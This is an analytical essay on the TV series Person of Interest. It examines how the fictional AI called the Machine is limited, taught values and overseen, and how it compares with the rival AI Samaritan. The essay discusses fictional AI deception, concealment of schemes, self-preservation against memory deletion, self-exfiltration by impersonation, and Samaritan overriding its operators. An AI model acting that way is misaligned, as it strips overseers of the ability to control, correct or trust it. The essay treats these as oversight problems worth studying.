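The Machine's pleading in 2006 is moving, but it isn't very good evidence that its memories mattered to it. Forty-two earlier versions had tried to deceive or kill Finch, and a deceptive one would have pleaded too. The Thornhill scheme is better evidence because the Machine hid it for months, so it can't have been a performance for Finch. The Machine went to great trouble to keep its memories, which suggests that they mattered to it.

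But the Thornhill case also supports Finch's position. Even under the strictest limits he could devise, the Machine made $20 million in a day, invented a man and hired an office full of people under false pretences. It later impersonated a senior official to steal itself from a government vault. Its motives may have been good, but Finch had no reliable way to know that beforehand.

Root's strongest reply is that the Machine went on saving people after its release, when nothing forced it to. But one good outcome doesn't show that the risk was small. The 42 failed versions don't show that it was large either, because Finch hadn't managed to teach them to care about anyone, and the Machine he released was similarly powerful but may have differed in character.

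As the Machine restarts after the crash, it displays the Latin question "Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("Who will guard the guards themselves?") in binary. Finch has to guard against both the Machine and the people who use it, and a limit that works against one may do nothing about the other.

| Limit | What it keeps people from doing | What it keeps the Machine from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Only a number comes out | Reading strangers' private lives | Explaining or arguing for a plan |
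| Sealed code | Aiming it at targets they choose | Very little, since it maintains itself |
| No voice, coded calls | Understanding intercepted messages | Persuading or bargaining |
| Nightly deletion | Searching old irrelevant cases | Forming lasting attachments and plans |

Root is mainly angry about what the limits do to the Machine, while much of Finch's best evidence for them is about people. After the *Person of Interest* episode "Zero Day", Root's talk of setting the Machine free sounded much less crazy to the A.V. Club's reviewer. A week later, after "God Mode", in which the government murders its own engineers, he thought events had justified Finch's paranoia. The two judgments are compatible, because a murderous government is a reason to keep officials away from the Machine's data and code, but not in itself a reason to erase the Machine's memory.

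One could accept Root's complaint about the memory and still refuse to let anyone, including Root, search the data. The way she used her 24 hours is a reason to refuse. But memory also lets the Machine carry out long plans, as the move from Hanford suggests, so Finch could not restore its memory without giving it more power.

Forced to choose between the two dangers, Finch freed the Machine rather than leave it with the government. This protected it from officials. In "Aletheia", Control, who runs the government's side of the programme, tortures Root to get administrative access and fails. "I don't belong to anyone anymore," the Machine says through Root, as quoted in TV Tropes' *Recap*. Root's 24 hours of full access had ended long before, but Finch no longer decides who may see what the Machine sees, and later in the third season it gives her a constant connection through an implant in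 her ear.

No one outside can inspect the Machine either. The fourth season reveals that it has moved into the national power grid, in boxes that Thornhill Utilities, another invented company, installs and maintains. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine forbids the staff to look inside, and one person who did disappeared. By "Prophets", Finch has watched the released Machine save people for more than a year. He tells Root that it now has both a voice and a memory, "and it terrifies me".

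## How the Machine is taught values and makes decisions

Finch limited what the Machine could do and also tried to teach it values. This teaching still mattered after most of the limits were gone. Flashbacks show the lessons from the Machine's first day, 1 January 2002, into 2003.

### The coffee shop and the casino

Finch first teaches the Machine to find people, starting with himself. He talks to it through surveillance cameras and lets it track his phone, and in one scene it spots him through a webcam in a coffee shop. Reviewing *Person of Interest* for Doux Reviews, sunbunny compares these sessions to training a dog.

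On day 614, which would be in September 2003, Finch takes the Machine to a casino in Atlantic City to test its predictions, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Contingency*. Its blackjack advice is bad at first, but improves so much that he keeps winning. He decides that keeping the money would be wrong, so on his last hand, holding an eight and a seven, he takes a jack, goes over 21 and loses it. As he walks away, the Machine sends the word "stay" to his phone several times. In blackjack that means taking no more cards, but here it is a warning that a car is about to hit him. Finch tells the Machine that it exists to help people, not him.

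This lesson is odd, because an impartial guardian would warn Finch about the car just as it would warn anyone else. He seems to want something stricter, perhaps because he can't tell whether a warning is impartial or the start of an attachment.

The same episode, set partly in 2012, shows the downside of the lesson. Root has kidnapped Finch, and when Reese asks the Machine for help, it gives him the number of Leon Tao, a money launderer whom a white supremacist gang wants to kill. Reese works out that Finch designed the Machine not to rescue its creator, and threatens to quit. The Machine then gives him the number of Hanna Frey, a girl who went missing in 1991, which is his first clue to where Finch is.

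The Machine may or may not have broken Finch's rule here. If Reese quit, nobody would receive the numbers and other people would die, so he had given the Machine an impartial reason to save one particular man.

*Tales from the cyborg society* (Trapero-Llobera, 2020) describes the training as a parent-child relationship in which both sides learn. Finch takes the Machine for walks, plays games with it and shows it everyday dangers, and it makes up for the affection he lacks. That helps explain why it became attached to him. The lessons survived the later nightly deletions, presumably because they had become part of its core code.

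In the last episode, the Machine explains what it learned. It was built to predict people, but to do that "you have to truly understand them", as TV Tropes' *Person Of Interest S 05 E 13* quotes it. It broke their lives down into moments and looked for the ones that explained what they did. But understanding people isn't the same as caring about them, since a good con artist also understands his victims very well.

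### Kings and pawns

Finch most directly teaches the Machine to care about people during a game of chess. In 2003 he sits alone at a board in Battery Park, New York, moving the pieces for both sides while the Machine texts him its moves. A passer-by offers him a game, and he says he is playing with a friend who is "a little shy" and "somewhat indecisive".

The Machine can't decide on its first chess move. Finch tells it that there are 72,084 possible games by the second move and 9 million by the third. It texts back that there are 318 billion by the fourth. Finch says nobody could predict them all, but a player who makes an early mistake has a nearly infinite number of ways to fix it, "so you should simply relax, and play". The fan transcript *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy* records the exchange.

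The Machine opens a chess game against Finch by moving a pawn one square, to f3. Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else* calls this a weak opening that can lead to Fool's Mate, the quickest checkmate in chess. In a later game, the Machine makes a risky queen sacrifice and Finch checkmates it. By the end of the afternoon, it plays like a grandmaster and asks for another game.

Finch refuses and says he doesn't enjoy chess because it comes from a brutal age when everybody believed that some people were worth more than others. He tells the Machine, "Real people aren't pieces," and says they are "not a thing that you can sacrifice". He adds that anyone who looks on the world as a game of chess deserves to lose.

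Finch is in effect giving the Machine two rules, that nobody is worth more than anybody else and that nobody may be sacrificed. Both forbid giving up a pawn to save a king. But they can conflict when one death might save a hundred people, because if every life has the same value, a hundred lives are worth more than one.

Finch didn't live up to either rule very well. Until Ingram's death he ignored the irrelevant list, arguing that people have always died and "We can't save all of them", a line TV Tropes lists under "the needs of the many". He had built a system that labeled some murder victims irrelevant, which is close to calling them pawns, though he could reply that failing to save a stranger isn't the same as sacrificing one.

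### A decision in a frozen moment

The chess games are flashbacks in "If-Then-Else", a January 2015 episode written by Denise Thé. Samaritan has crashed the stock market, and Finch, Reese, Root and Fusco go to the basement of the New York Stock Exchange to install software that will stop the collapse. Armed Samaritan operatives trap them in a break room. Shaw is on a subway train with an employee who has the server room code. Gary, a man who lost everything in the crash, is threatening to blow up the train.

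Root asks the Machine for help, and the picture freezes. The rest of the story takes place mostly inside the Machine while it considers what to tell her.

The Machine uses a tree search. A program using this method lists the actions it could take now, how others might respond to each, what it could do next, and so on, so that the possibilities branch out like a tree. It scores the situation at the end of each branch and takes the first step towards the best one. In chess, it usually assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. With less predictable opponents, it can weight each reply by how likely it is.

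The number of branches is a problem because ten choices at each of six steps already give a million endings. Chess programs limit the search by abandoning bad branches early and stopping before the end of the game. Similarly, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine discards options in which team members die and simplifies its simulations when time runs short.

Viewers see three options, although the numbers on screen suggest that the Machine has considered several hundred thousand.

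| Option | Who goes to the server room | Who opens the way out | What happens on the train | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336,742 | Finch and Root | Reese and Fusco | Shaw kills Gary | Finch dies and the market collapses |
| 506,738 | Reese and Fusco | Finch and Root | Shaw kills Gary | Reese and Root die and the market collapses |
| 833,333 | All four | All four, afterwards | Shaw talks Gary out of it | The market recovers, but the team will probably die |

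The episode doesn't reveal that the first option is a simulation until Finch has been shot dead.

Fusco's behavior in a gunfight doesn't follow fixed rules the way chess does, so the Machine has to imagine how its friends will act. It does this quite well. In a review of the *Person of Interest* episode, sunbunny points out that the Machine correctly predicts Fusco will ask whom Root is talking to. It also predicts that he will call her by the name of a nut-based food, but it guesses "Nutter Butter" and "Nutella", and he actually says "Banana Nut Crunch".

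By the third simulation, the Machine has replaced dialogue with descriptions of it. Reese says "Coolly delivered sadistic warning" and Root answers Fusco with "Funny yet insightful retort". The substitution is funny, and it is also a sensible way to save computing time, because the exact words rarely affect who gets shot.

Many game-playing programs choose their moves by tree search, and the episode gets the main features of that method right. Nussbaum, in PopMatters, praises the episode for showing a decision tree, which she calls a core component of all real-world AI design. That is too broad, since a program that recognises faces, for example, needn't search through possible futures.

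### The chosen plan and its price

The Machine picks option 833,333, which has a survival rate of only 2.07%. Sunbunny treats this figure as the chance of saving everyone, while TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* (2015) calls it an average survival rate. If TVLine is right, the chance that all four live can't be higher than 2.07%, because it can't exceed the survival chance of the person in most danger, which is at most the average. It could be close to 2.07%, though, because people waiting for the same elevator will tend to live or die together.

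The first part of the plan works. Shaw talks Gary down with advice from Fusco. She asks the other passengers how much they lost in the crash, and he realises that he isn't alone. She gets the code, and the team installs the software and saves the market.

On the way out, operatives shoot Reese and Root. The team's odds are around 1.3% and falling when Shaw arrives with more firepower, and they jump to about 20%, by sunbunny's reading of the screen. Then the elevator won't move until somebody presses an override button on the far side of a hallway full of gunfire. Shaw kisses Root to stop her arguing, pushes her into the elevator and runs for the button. The others watch Samaritan's operative Martine shoot her as the doors close. Shaw turns out to be alive, but Samaritan's people have her.

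The Machine probably didn't choose the plan intending to trade Shaw for the rest of the team, because the odds jumped when she arrived. If it had been counting on her, its forecast would already have included her, and her arrival would have changed little. Suppose the team had a 1.3% chance before she came and a 20.53% chance once she was there. Then the Machine can have given her arrival a probability of at most 1.3 divided by 20.53, or about 6%, since a higher probability would have pushed the earlier figure above 1.3%.

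### Whether the choice obeys the lesson

Sunbunny thinks the Machine obeyed Finch. A chess player would have given up Fusco, the easiest member of the team to replace, but the Machine looked for a plan that might save the whole team. WhatCulture's *10 Best Person Of Interest Episodes* agrees that the Machine took Finch's words to heart, on the grounds that it put saving the team ahead of preventing the financial crisis. That doesn't fit the plot, because in the chosen plan the team fixes the market first and looks for the exit afterwards. As Crooks and Liars' *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code* (2015) points out, the Machine could have protected the team by letting the market fall.

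The A.V. Club's review of the *Person of Interest* episode describes the choice more accurately. Every life has equal value, so even a suicide bomber's is worth saving, yet the Machine lets the team risk their lives because the needs of the many come first. Those needs include preventing a crash that could lead to wars and famines, according to io9's *Holy Shit, Person of Interest. That Episode Was My Everything*.

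Letting people take a risk is different from sacrificing them. Option 833,333 doesn't require anyone to die, and the plan would work better if everyone lived. Unlike pawns, Finch and Root chose to go to the exchange, knowing it was dangerous, and Shaw chose to run for the button. Fusco is the hardest case, because he doesn't know the Machine exists and so can't know whose plan he is following.

A less flattering explanation also fits the Machine's behavior. It may protect the team because they are useful, as a chess player protects a piece. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the first two options fail partly because the Machine needs Finch to operate, Root to communicate and Reese to carry out missions. The Machine also labels Fusco a "secondary asset", which seems inconsistent with Finch's lesson that people don't come in ranks. The survival rate covers only the team and not the operatives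 shooting at them, although the lesson made no exception for enemies.

The Machine's motives are hard to separate because the kind plan was also the best one. The team had better odds together than split up, and sparing Gary got Shaw the code and kept her out of jail. Only a case where sacrificing someone was the better plan would show whether the Machine would refuse to do it.

### The congressman in "Death Benefit"

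Such a case had come up nine months earlier, in "Death Benefit", near the end of the third season. The Machine sends the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who publicly opposes mass surveillance. Reese joins his security detail but can't find anyone who wants to hurt him. Decima is following him, so Reese and Finch take him away to protect him. They capture one of Decima's men, who tells them that Decima has been trying to protect McCourt too.

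McCourt then admits that, in return for stock tips, he will push through legislation giving Decima access to the government's surveillance feeds, which Samaritan needs. Nobody else is planning to kill McCourt, so Reese concludes that the Machine has sent the team to do it.

The Machine never says so, and the team has only McCourt's number. It may have foreseen that they would find out about the deal and kill him, and sent his number as it would for any other victim. But they would have had no reason to go near him without the number, so on that reading the warning created the danger. Reese's reading makes more sense, although the Machine could by then have explained itself through Root's implant and apparently didn't. It may have wanted to leave the decision to them.

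The argument for killing McCourt is that Samaritan will cause many deaths if it gets the feeds, and he is about to help it get them. He won't change his mind when Finch pleads with him. The Machine's predictions are almost always right, and Finch himself believes that it would ask for a death only if a great many lives were at stake.

If one simply counted lives, even a doubtful forecast would justify killing McCourt. Killing him would take one life, while a 1% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths would save ten on average. If a large enough number of lives can outweigh the rule against sacrifice, the rule will fail whenever someone predicts a large enough disaster, and an AI built to predict disasters will always be able to predict one. To have any effect here, the rule has to forbid killing him however many lives that might save.

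Finch holds to it in that form, but Reese and Shaw are prepared to shoot McCourt. The authorities arrive while the three are still divided, and the team flees, leaving McCourt alive. Shaw is shot in the leg. Finch has lost faith in the Machine and leaves the team.

The team's refusal to kill McCourt has serious consequences for them. After talking with McCourt, a senator agrees to a 24-hour test of Samaritan, and Greer first orders it to find Finch. Samaritan's survival also leads to the trap at the stock exchange, where Shaw is captured.

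It isn't clear that killing McCourt would have prevented any of this. Greer also planned to get the feeds by staging a terrorist attack, which he carries out three episodes later. The murder of a congressman known for defending privacy might have served Greer's purpose nearly as well. Finch's group could also have ruined McCourt without killing him, since he had just confessed to taking stock tips for legislation. A forecast that Samaritan would be terrible could be correct without showing that McCourt's death would stop it.

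The bigger problem is that Finch built the Machine to detect planned killings, and McCourt wasn't planning one. He was going to use his vote and influence corruptly, and people might have died as a result. If a guardian is allowed to have a legislator killed for what his laws will lead to, it controls the country's policies, even if it is right about them.

The Machine may have reached its conclusion by following Finch's first rule. If nobody is worth more than anybody else, McCourt's life counts the same as the life of each of Samaritan's future victims, and together they outweigh him. Finch had taught the two rules together over a chessboard, where they agree, and he seems not to have noticed that they could conflict.

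### Root's reform

Root begins as the opposite of what Finch wanted the Machine to be. She loves the Machine but despises people, whom she calls "bad code", and has murdered several of them. The Machine still makes her its analog interface, which gives her access to what it knows about everyone.

Early in the third season, Root tells her doctor at a psychiatric hospital that the Machine is keeping her there because they disagree about "methodology". According to Nussbaum, the disagreement is about whether to treat people with contempt or compassion. Root's behavior doesn't improve right away. She uses the Machine to learn about the doctor's unhealthy habits, and after it helps her escape, she abducts Shaw to get help with a rescue. But the errands it sends her on increasingly involve saving people. When Finch locks her up in the library, she helps save Reese's life, then returns to her cell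 instead of fleeing.

In the episode "Root Path", Root asks Finch how badly he had to break the Machine to make it care about people so much. He answers that teaching it to care is "what made it work", and offers to do the same for her "if you'd let me".

Those last words are a fair starting point for telling moral education from manipulation. Root knows that the Machine is teaching her and what it wants her to believe. She argues back, sometimes for weeks, and the Machine lets her see the results of its method in the people she saves. Very few of the people the Machine affects are treated this way.

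Root, however, worships the Machine, her teacher. It decides what she hears and for a time keeps her in a hospital. Trapero-Llobera compares her to a video game character controlled by the Machine. Nussbaum writes that choosing Root was a way to both control and reform her.

In "If-Then-Else", the Machine can simulate a conversation with Root before having it, and could presumably try many versions and use the one that changes her mind. In the simulations, Shaw shoots Gary after taking Reese's advice and spares him after taking Fusco's. An AI that can predict this can steer Shaw just by influencing whose call she gets. A human teacher also guesses how a pupil will respond, but the pupil can surprise the teacher and might win the argument.

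Root's actions when the Machine is silent are better evidence of her values than what she says while it is talking to her. In the fourth-season episode "Prophets", it has stopped speaking to her because Samaritan might be listening, and she tells Finch that she is afraid. Samaritan's operatives are hunting Simon Lee, a political pollster who has noticed a rigged election. Root draws them away from him and does not stop when Martine shoots her. The Machine had sent the team Lee's number, but it had not told Root to risk her life for him.

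## Who knows about the guardian, and who can object

Root can argue with the Machine because she knows it exists, which hardly anyone else does. In a flashback in the *Person of Interest* episode "No Good Deed", Nathan Ingram tells Alicia Corwin, an official involved in handing the Machine over to the government, that only eight people know about it. Corwin, visibly shocked, says there are seven, and Ingram tries to laugh it off. The eighth is presumably Finch, who stayed hidden while Ingram dealt with the government as his front man.

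More people find out over the next few years, but most of them learn only a part.

| Who | What they know | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Finch | How he built the Machine and what he taught it | At first, stop it; after its release, ignore its numbers |
| Ingram | Much the same, including what happens to the irrelevant list | Argue with Finch or go to the press |
| A few officials | That a machine produces the relevant numbers | End the programme, or silence people who ask about it |
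| Operatives such as Shaw | A name from "Research" | Refuse an order, at some risk |
| Detective Fusco | That Reese and Finch hear about crimes early | Refuse to help |
| Most people rescued | That a stranger turned up | Very little |
| The public | Leaked documents about a programme that a senator denies | Protest against surveillance in general |

The police who help have to rely on what they see Reese do. In the first-season episode "Number Crunch", Joss Carter finds him bleeding in a car park with Finch beside him. She orders them to stop, hesitates, then holsters her gun and helps Finch get him into the car. A few of the people rescued eventually find out about the Machine. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Persons of Interest*, it later recruits three of them to save others.

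### What the secret protects

There are good reasons to keep some facts about the Machine secret. Members of Vigilance, a violent privacy movement in the third season, know that somebody is watching them, so they destroy their phones and pass messages through storage lockers. A bomber who knew how the Machine picks people out could do the same. Root and Decima both tried to seize the Machine after learning it existed.

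These are reasons to hide the Machine's methods, location and current cases, but they don't show that its existence has to be secret. American wiretap law is public, even though the police don't tell suspects when they are listening, so voters can object to the law without alerting any particular criminal.

The government in *Person of Interest* hides the Machine even from its own staff. In "No Good Deed", an intelligence analyst named Henry Peck starts asking questions that lead towards the Machine, though he doesn't know it exists. He tries to reach the deputy director of the NSA, which is roughly what a conscientious employee should do. Somebody plants drugs in his flat, his employer fires him, and a hit squad comes after him. Peck works out that there must be a machine and arranges to meet a reporter.

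Finch turns up instead. He confirms that Peck is right, tells him to stop asking questions, and gives him a passport, plane tickets and access to a bank account. This probably saves Peck's life. It also achieves much of what the hit squad wanted, because Peck never tells his story to the press.

### Ingram's objection

The day before the government takes delivery of the Machine, Finch talks about the lives it has saved, and Ingram objects that it has saved only "relevant" lives. IMDb's *Person of Interest (2011–2016)* records his repeated line, "Everyone is relevant to someone." He also asks what they will do if the government misuses the Machine. Finch answers that they have to trust it, and that a back door could compromise it. Ingram builds one anyway and names the program "Contingency".

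The irrelevant list involved a substantial number of deaths. Finch later testifies that the Machine had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives by the time of the handover. At the rate he quotes to Reese, one murder every 18 hours, New York alone loses 4,000 people in a little over eight years. Not all those murders are planned, but the Machine also watches the rest of the country.

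After Finch shuts the back door, Ingram decides to tell a reporter about the Machine. Finch warns him that people who worked on the programme have been disappearing and that the government will kill him too. Ingram goes ahead and invites Finch to join him at the ferry terminal.

Hersh, an agent who works for Control, stops him. According to a MetaFilter recap of the *Person of Interest* episode "God Mode", Hersh has captured a man named Asif who planned to blow himself up in a van full of explosives. Hersh sedates him, drives him to the dock in the van, ties his hands to the steering wheel and leaves. The explosion destroys the ferry and kills Ingram, and investigators will find a real terrorist and a real bomb. Finch, badly hurt, sees his fiancée Grace searching for him among the casualties. Government agents are nearby, so he lets her think he is dead.

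Back at the library, Finch finds Ingram's number on the irrelevant list and watches the Machine delete it. Screen Rant concludes that Ingram could have been saved, which may be right, although Finch already knew his friend was in danger and would mainly have learned from the number that the danger was close. Marking the case as relevant wouldn't have helped, because the warning would have gone to the government, which was planning the murder. Only the back door could have got the warning to someone who wanted Ingram alive.

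### Shaw and the source she can't question

In "Relevance", Shaw and her partner Michael Cole are told whom to kill by "Research", which they believe is a Pentagon group. They are not allowed to ask how it gets its information. But Cole has looked into Daniel Aquino, an engineer they killed, and found that his money came from the US government. Cole thinks Research may have made a mistake. Their superiors fear that he has found out about the Machine, and they send a team that kills him. Shaw escapes with the help of Reese, whom she shoots because she mistakes him for another assassin.

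Research may not have been wrong about Aquino. He had apparently worked on the building that housed the Machine, and according to the "God Mode" recap, Control had Shaw murder him. If so, officials disguised the killing of an inconvenient witness as counterterrorism. Finch had sealed the Machine so that nobody could add a name to its list. But Shaw saw only what her superiors passed on, so she could not tell whether a name came from the Machine or from one of them.

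Shaw objects by finding the officials responsible for Cole's death. She hands back his evidence, shoots the man who ordered the killing, and walks out. Hersh then poisons her on a crowded street, and she survives only because Reese has arranged for an antidote. Her returning the evidence suggests that she objects to Cole's death rather than to the programme.

Even Special Counsel, the man she confronts, is killed in "God Mode", and his last words are "Fair enough." Control tells Hersh to seal the room where the Machine used to be, and Hersh shoots the caretaker, his own men and finally Special Counsel.

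### How Peter Brandt became Peter Collier

Vigilance is the only organised public opposition to surveillance in the series, and its leader, Peter Brandt, has a real grievance. In 2010 he is preparing for law school with help from his brother Jesse, a recovering alcoholic. FBI agents arrest Jesse on a national security warrant and won't tell Peter the charges. A prosecutor eventually shows Peter photographs of Jesse with a man named Aziz, whose cousin belongs to a terrorist group, and says that surveillance doesn't lie. Jesse kills himself in jail, according to the Person of Interest Wiki. After the funeral, Aziz offers his condolences and explains that Jesse was his sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous.

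io9's *On Person of Interest, the U.S. Government Gets What It Deserves* says that the photographs did lie. Strictly, they were accurate, and the prosecutor drew the wrong conclusion from them. That is worse for a surveillance programme, because better cameras wouldn't have helped. Jesse could have cleared the matter up in a sentence if somebody had told him what they suspected and listened to the answer.

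Someone then texts Peter anonymously, offering to tell him what really happened. Men grab him and leave him in a storage container with a computer screen, a mask, a gun and some money. The writer on the screen says that Vigilance is looking for a leader and that his name will be Peter Collier if he accepts, which he does.

Two years later his group celebrates taking down a street camera, and the same unknown writer says they need to do more. Collier moves from targeting cameras to targeting people, and kills Wayne Kruger, whose company sold its users' personal information. When a member named Adams urges him to blow something up, Collier says they aren't terrorists, reveals that Adams is an undercover FBI agent, and shoots him.

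Vigilance also has one real success, when it steals classified documents about "Northern Lights", the government's code name for the Machine's programme, and publishes them worldwide. Senator Ross Garrison denies that the Machine exists, then orders Control to shut the programme down. The scandal makes officials wary of Samaritan. Manuel Rivera, an adviser to the president, refuses at first to back Decima's request for the government's surveillance feeds because the president won't risk another scandal.

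Nolan described the same mechanism to Smithsonian magazine, saying that governments need a crisis or a scandal to make them police themselves. A secret programme can run for years without either. The leak had caused a scandal, and by the end of the season it was the main thing keeping Samaritan from the feeds.

### The trial

Vigilance then cuts New York's power with a computer worm, kills an NSA general and kidnaps Rivera, Garrison, Control, Greer and Finch. In "Deus Ex Machina", the third-season finale, Collier puts them on trial as representatives of the US government. According to IMDb, he uses hostages as lawyers, jurors and press, and his technicians tell him 12 million people are watching the live broadcast.

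Collier calls Rivera first. Rivera shouts that Collier has no right to try anybody, and Collier shoots him. Rivera is the first person executed for the surveillance state, although as an official he had been reluctant to extend it.

Garrison testifies that he only cleaned up other people's mess, and names Control. She refuses to confirm or deny anything, and the jury finds her guilty. In her defence, quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*, she says she carried the wounded out of the Pentagon on 11 September and has hunted the people responsible ever since. She asks whether Collier wants to shoot her because she "had to tap a few phone calls, read a few e-mails". If so, she says, he should shoot himself next, because he has broken just as many laws.

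She is right about Collier, but his crimes don't excuse hers, and she leaves out most of what she has done. The jury never hears about Ingram, Cole or Aquino, because the people who could have told it are dead or in hiding.

Collier is about to have her killed when Finch stands up and says that he built the Machine. He offers to explain everything if Collier spares the others. According to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014), his main argument besides the 4,000 lives is that he worried about what others, who wouldn't worry, might build if he didn't. Collier doesn't believe that Finch gave "one thought about people's rights".

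Collier is wrong about that, since Finch worried about little else and crippled his own invention because of it. Samaritan also confirms Finch's fear of what others would build. These points explain why he built the Machine carefully, but not why he decided alone. His figure of 4,000 lives may well be true, but the jurors can't check it and have only his word.

The trial is unfair. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* argues that Collier has reproduced the injustice he wants to end, and Doux Reviews' reviewer of the *Person of Interest* finale was annoyed by his "smug assertions" that the trial was fair. Unlike Jesse, Control at least hears the accusation and gets to answer it. But gunmen have kidnapped the jurors, so they aren't free to acquit her.

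### What Greer's confession does to the objection

Decima's men storm the building and take Collier and Finch to a nearby roof, where Greer explains that he was the anonymous writer. He created Vigilance because the Machine was working so well that people had forgotten how bad things could be, and he needed an atrocity to remind them. A bomb in the courthouse basement is set to explode when the electricity comes back, and Vigilance will get the blame. Hersh, who drove the van to Ingram's ferry, dies trying to disarm it. One of Greer's men shoots Collier. Garrison gives Samaritan the feeds, and it starts by finding the remaining members of Vigilance so that Decima's men and the police can kill them.

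Earlier in the season, Garrison had worried that a new surveillance system would be too controversial. According to a recap of the *Person of Interest* episode "Death Benefit", Greer assures him that he can eliminate any opposition. The finale reveals that Greer was running the opposition himself, so his assurance was more than a boast.

None of this refutes Collier's argument, since nothing suggests that Greer arranged Jesse's arrest. Greer seems to have looked for somebody the government had really wronged, because a real grievance was more useful for recruiting than an invented one. But Vigilance fails as a check on anybody, since its last act persuades the government to approve the kind of surveillance it was founded to prevent.

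For four years Collier took orders from someone he had never seen and couldn't question, and he wrongly assumed that this person shared his goals. He might have noticed his mistake sooner. Shaw made the same mistake about Research.

The twist also means that the public never hears the case. Greer's company, Decima, made the broadcasting equipment, and the real audience was one person. When Finch finally testifies truthfully about the Machine, only Decima and the people in the room hear him. Viewers therefore never find out whether ordinary Americans, told about the attacks and about Jesse, would have wanted the Machine switched off. In 2013, Nolan was unsure how much surveillance the public would tolerate. His fellow showrunner Greg Plageman told Smithsonian magazine that convenience had dulled people's capacity for outrage.

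### Batman's phones and a promise to stop

Batman's phone system in *The Dark Knight* uses the microphones in Gotham's mobile phones as sonar, which gives him a moving picture of the whole city. Lucius Fox, who runs his company and supplies his equipment, tells him that this is wrong and too much power for one person. Batman answers that only Fox can operate it. Fox agrees to help once and says he'll resign if the system stays. After the Joker is caught, Fox types in his own name, as Batman told him to, and the system destroys itself.

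Nolan described it to Smithsonian magazine as a "devil's bargain" and asked what responsibility someone would feel after building such a thing for a single good purpose. Batman's promise is more convincing than Finch's, partly because the hunt for the Joker ends, whereas there will always be another murder to prevent. Batman also gives control to Fox, who disapproves of the machine and can see for himself that it is gone. Finch's colleague Ingram disapproved too, but Finch overruled him.

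Gotham's residents are no better off than New York's, though. They don't know that anyone listened to them, and Batman could build another system next year and ask somebody less scrupulous to run it. The arrangement gives them no say, only a kind of oversight by one man whom Batman picked and employs.

Catholic World Report's *Who watches the watchers?* finds respect for consent in *Person of Interest*. It says that people "cannot be protected against their wishes", and that those who refuse help die. That is fair once Reese has introduced himself, because the person can then tell him to go away. But by then he has usually searched her home and listened to her calls, and people have no chance to refuse those intrusions or the Machine's surveillance.

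Finch could reply that almost anyone would agree to be saved if there were time to ask. That seems a good enough answer for a victim with an hour to live. It doesn't apply to the millions of people whom the Machine watches but never needs to save, and somebody could have asked them over the years.

He could also argue that the public is safer with Finch's conscience than with the official overseers in the series: Control, who has people murdered, and Garrison, who hands the feeds to Decima. But Control and Garrison also worked in secret, and hardly anyone was in a position to question them, so their record is little evidence of how a court or a legislature would have acted if it had known the facts.

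## Samaritan: the same powers without the limits

At the end of the third season, Senator Garrison gives Samaritan access to surveillance feeds. The government had once paid for this AI and then cancelled it. Arthur Claypool, an old friend of Finch's from MIT, designed it for the NSA after the attacks of 11 September 2001, unaware that Finch was building the Machine at the same time.

### Claypool's thirty seconds

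On 24 February 2005, Claypool decided that his nearly finished program was "too perfect", so he made it delete parts of its own code and left it to recover, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*. He said it was going to "either live, or die trying, and it lived". It recovered using evolutionary algorithms, which produce many slightly altered versions of a program, keep the best and alter those again. After ten hours and 360,000 versions, it worked, but no chip was fast enough to run it at full power, and Claypool could keep it going for only 30 seconds.

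Finch had tried to teach the Machine that people matter, whereas Claypool's test favoured whichever version of Samaritan could keep running. The series never connects the test with Samaritan's later character, and Finch blames Greer for corrupting it, but survival did become one of Samaritan's two official aims.

The next day, the government destroyed Claypool's work. MetaFilter's recap of the *Person of Interest* episode "Lethe" records that Finch finds Congress had cut off the money. Officials told Claypool they were protecting civil liberties, but they had learned that the Machine worked and no longer needed a second one. Claypool adds that they left PRISM running so that people angry about it wouldn't look for anything worse. Doux Reviews, in its review of the same episode, calls him "a middling source, at best", which is fair, since he has a brain tumour and later admits to faking some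 of his memory loss.

Claypool had kept two backup drives in a bank. In "Aletheia" Finch persuades him to destroy them, but a woman posing as the bank's manager has already swapped them for replicas. She takes the real drives to John Greer, who murders her after she assures him that nobody else knows.

### From the government to Greer to Samaritan

Samaritan is an open system, which PopMatters describes as giving its operators everything it gathers and every conclusion it reaches. Its users can tell it to look for a particular person, while users of the Machine have to wait for a number. Garrison allows a 24-hour test over New York, which shows him how useful Samaritan is against terrorism, but Greer uses the test to hunt a private enemy, Finch. After four hours Samaritan has found several dozen terrorists but not Finch, so Decima kidnaps his former fiancée, Grace, and trades her for him.

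Garrison offers to buy Samaritan. Greer refuses and proposes that Decima keep control and pass on critical information, according to the Person of Interest Wiki. In a civil liberties scandal, Decima would take the blame and the government could deny everything. Garrison then promises Control an open system. At about the same time, Greer tells Finch, now his prisoner, that he does not intend to control Samaritan.

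When Samaritan comes online and asks Greer for his commands, he asks what it commands him to do. According to MetaFilter's account of the *Person of Interest* season finale, its screen then reads "Calculating Response". Root can't prevent the launch, but she has altered seven of Samaritan's servers so that it overlooks seven people, including herself, Finch, Reese and Shaw. For most of the next season, their safety depends on this fault, which Samaritan can't find.

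In the fourth-season episode "Control-Alt-Delete", Control learns that she can't rely on Garrison's promise. Her agents kill three suspected terrorists, but a fourth, Yasin Said, escapes with his laptop. She asks to see what is on it, and Samaritan refuses. When she catches Said, he says that he won an online puzzle and wrote software for a company whose name he never learned. She kills him anyway but begins to have doubts.

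Said may have been a terrorist, or Samaritan may have been using Control to kill its own programmers. Control can't tell which, because the system was open only to whoever ran it, and Samaritan now runs itself. Shaw was once in the same position, killing people for Control on the word of a source she couldn't question.

### How Samaritan uses people and institutions

Samaritan has a "dominant mandate" to eliminate threats to national security and an "auxiliary mandate" to eliminate threats to itself. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan interprets both loosely and has other goals that fall under neither. Soave, in *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, writes that it classifies all people as either assets or threats. It also has a "deviant" label for people who depart from social norms. The people given this label on screen include a suspected terrorist and members of Vigilance, but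 the definition would cover anyone eccentric.

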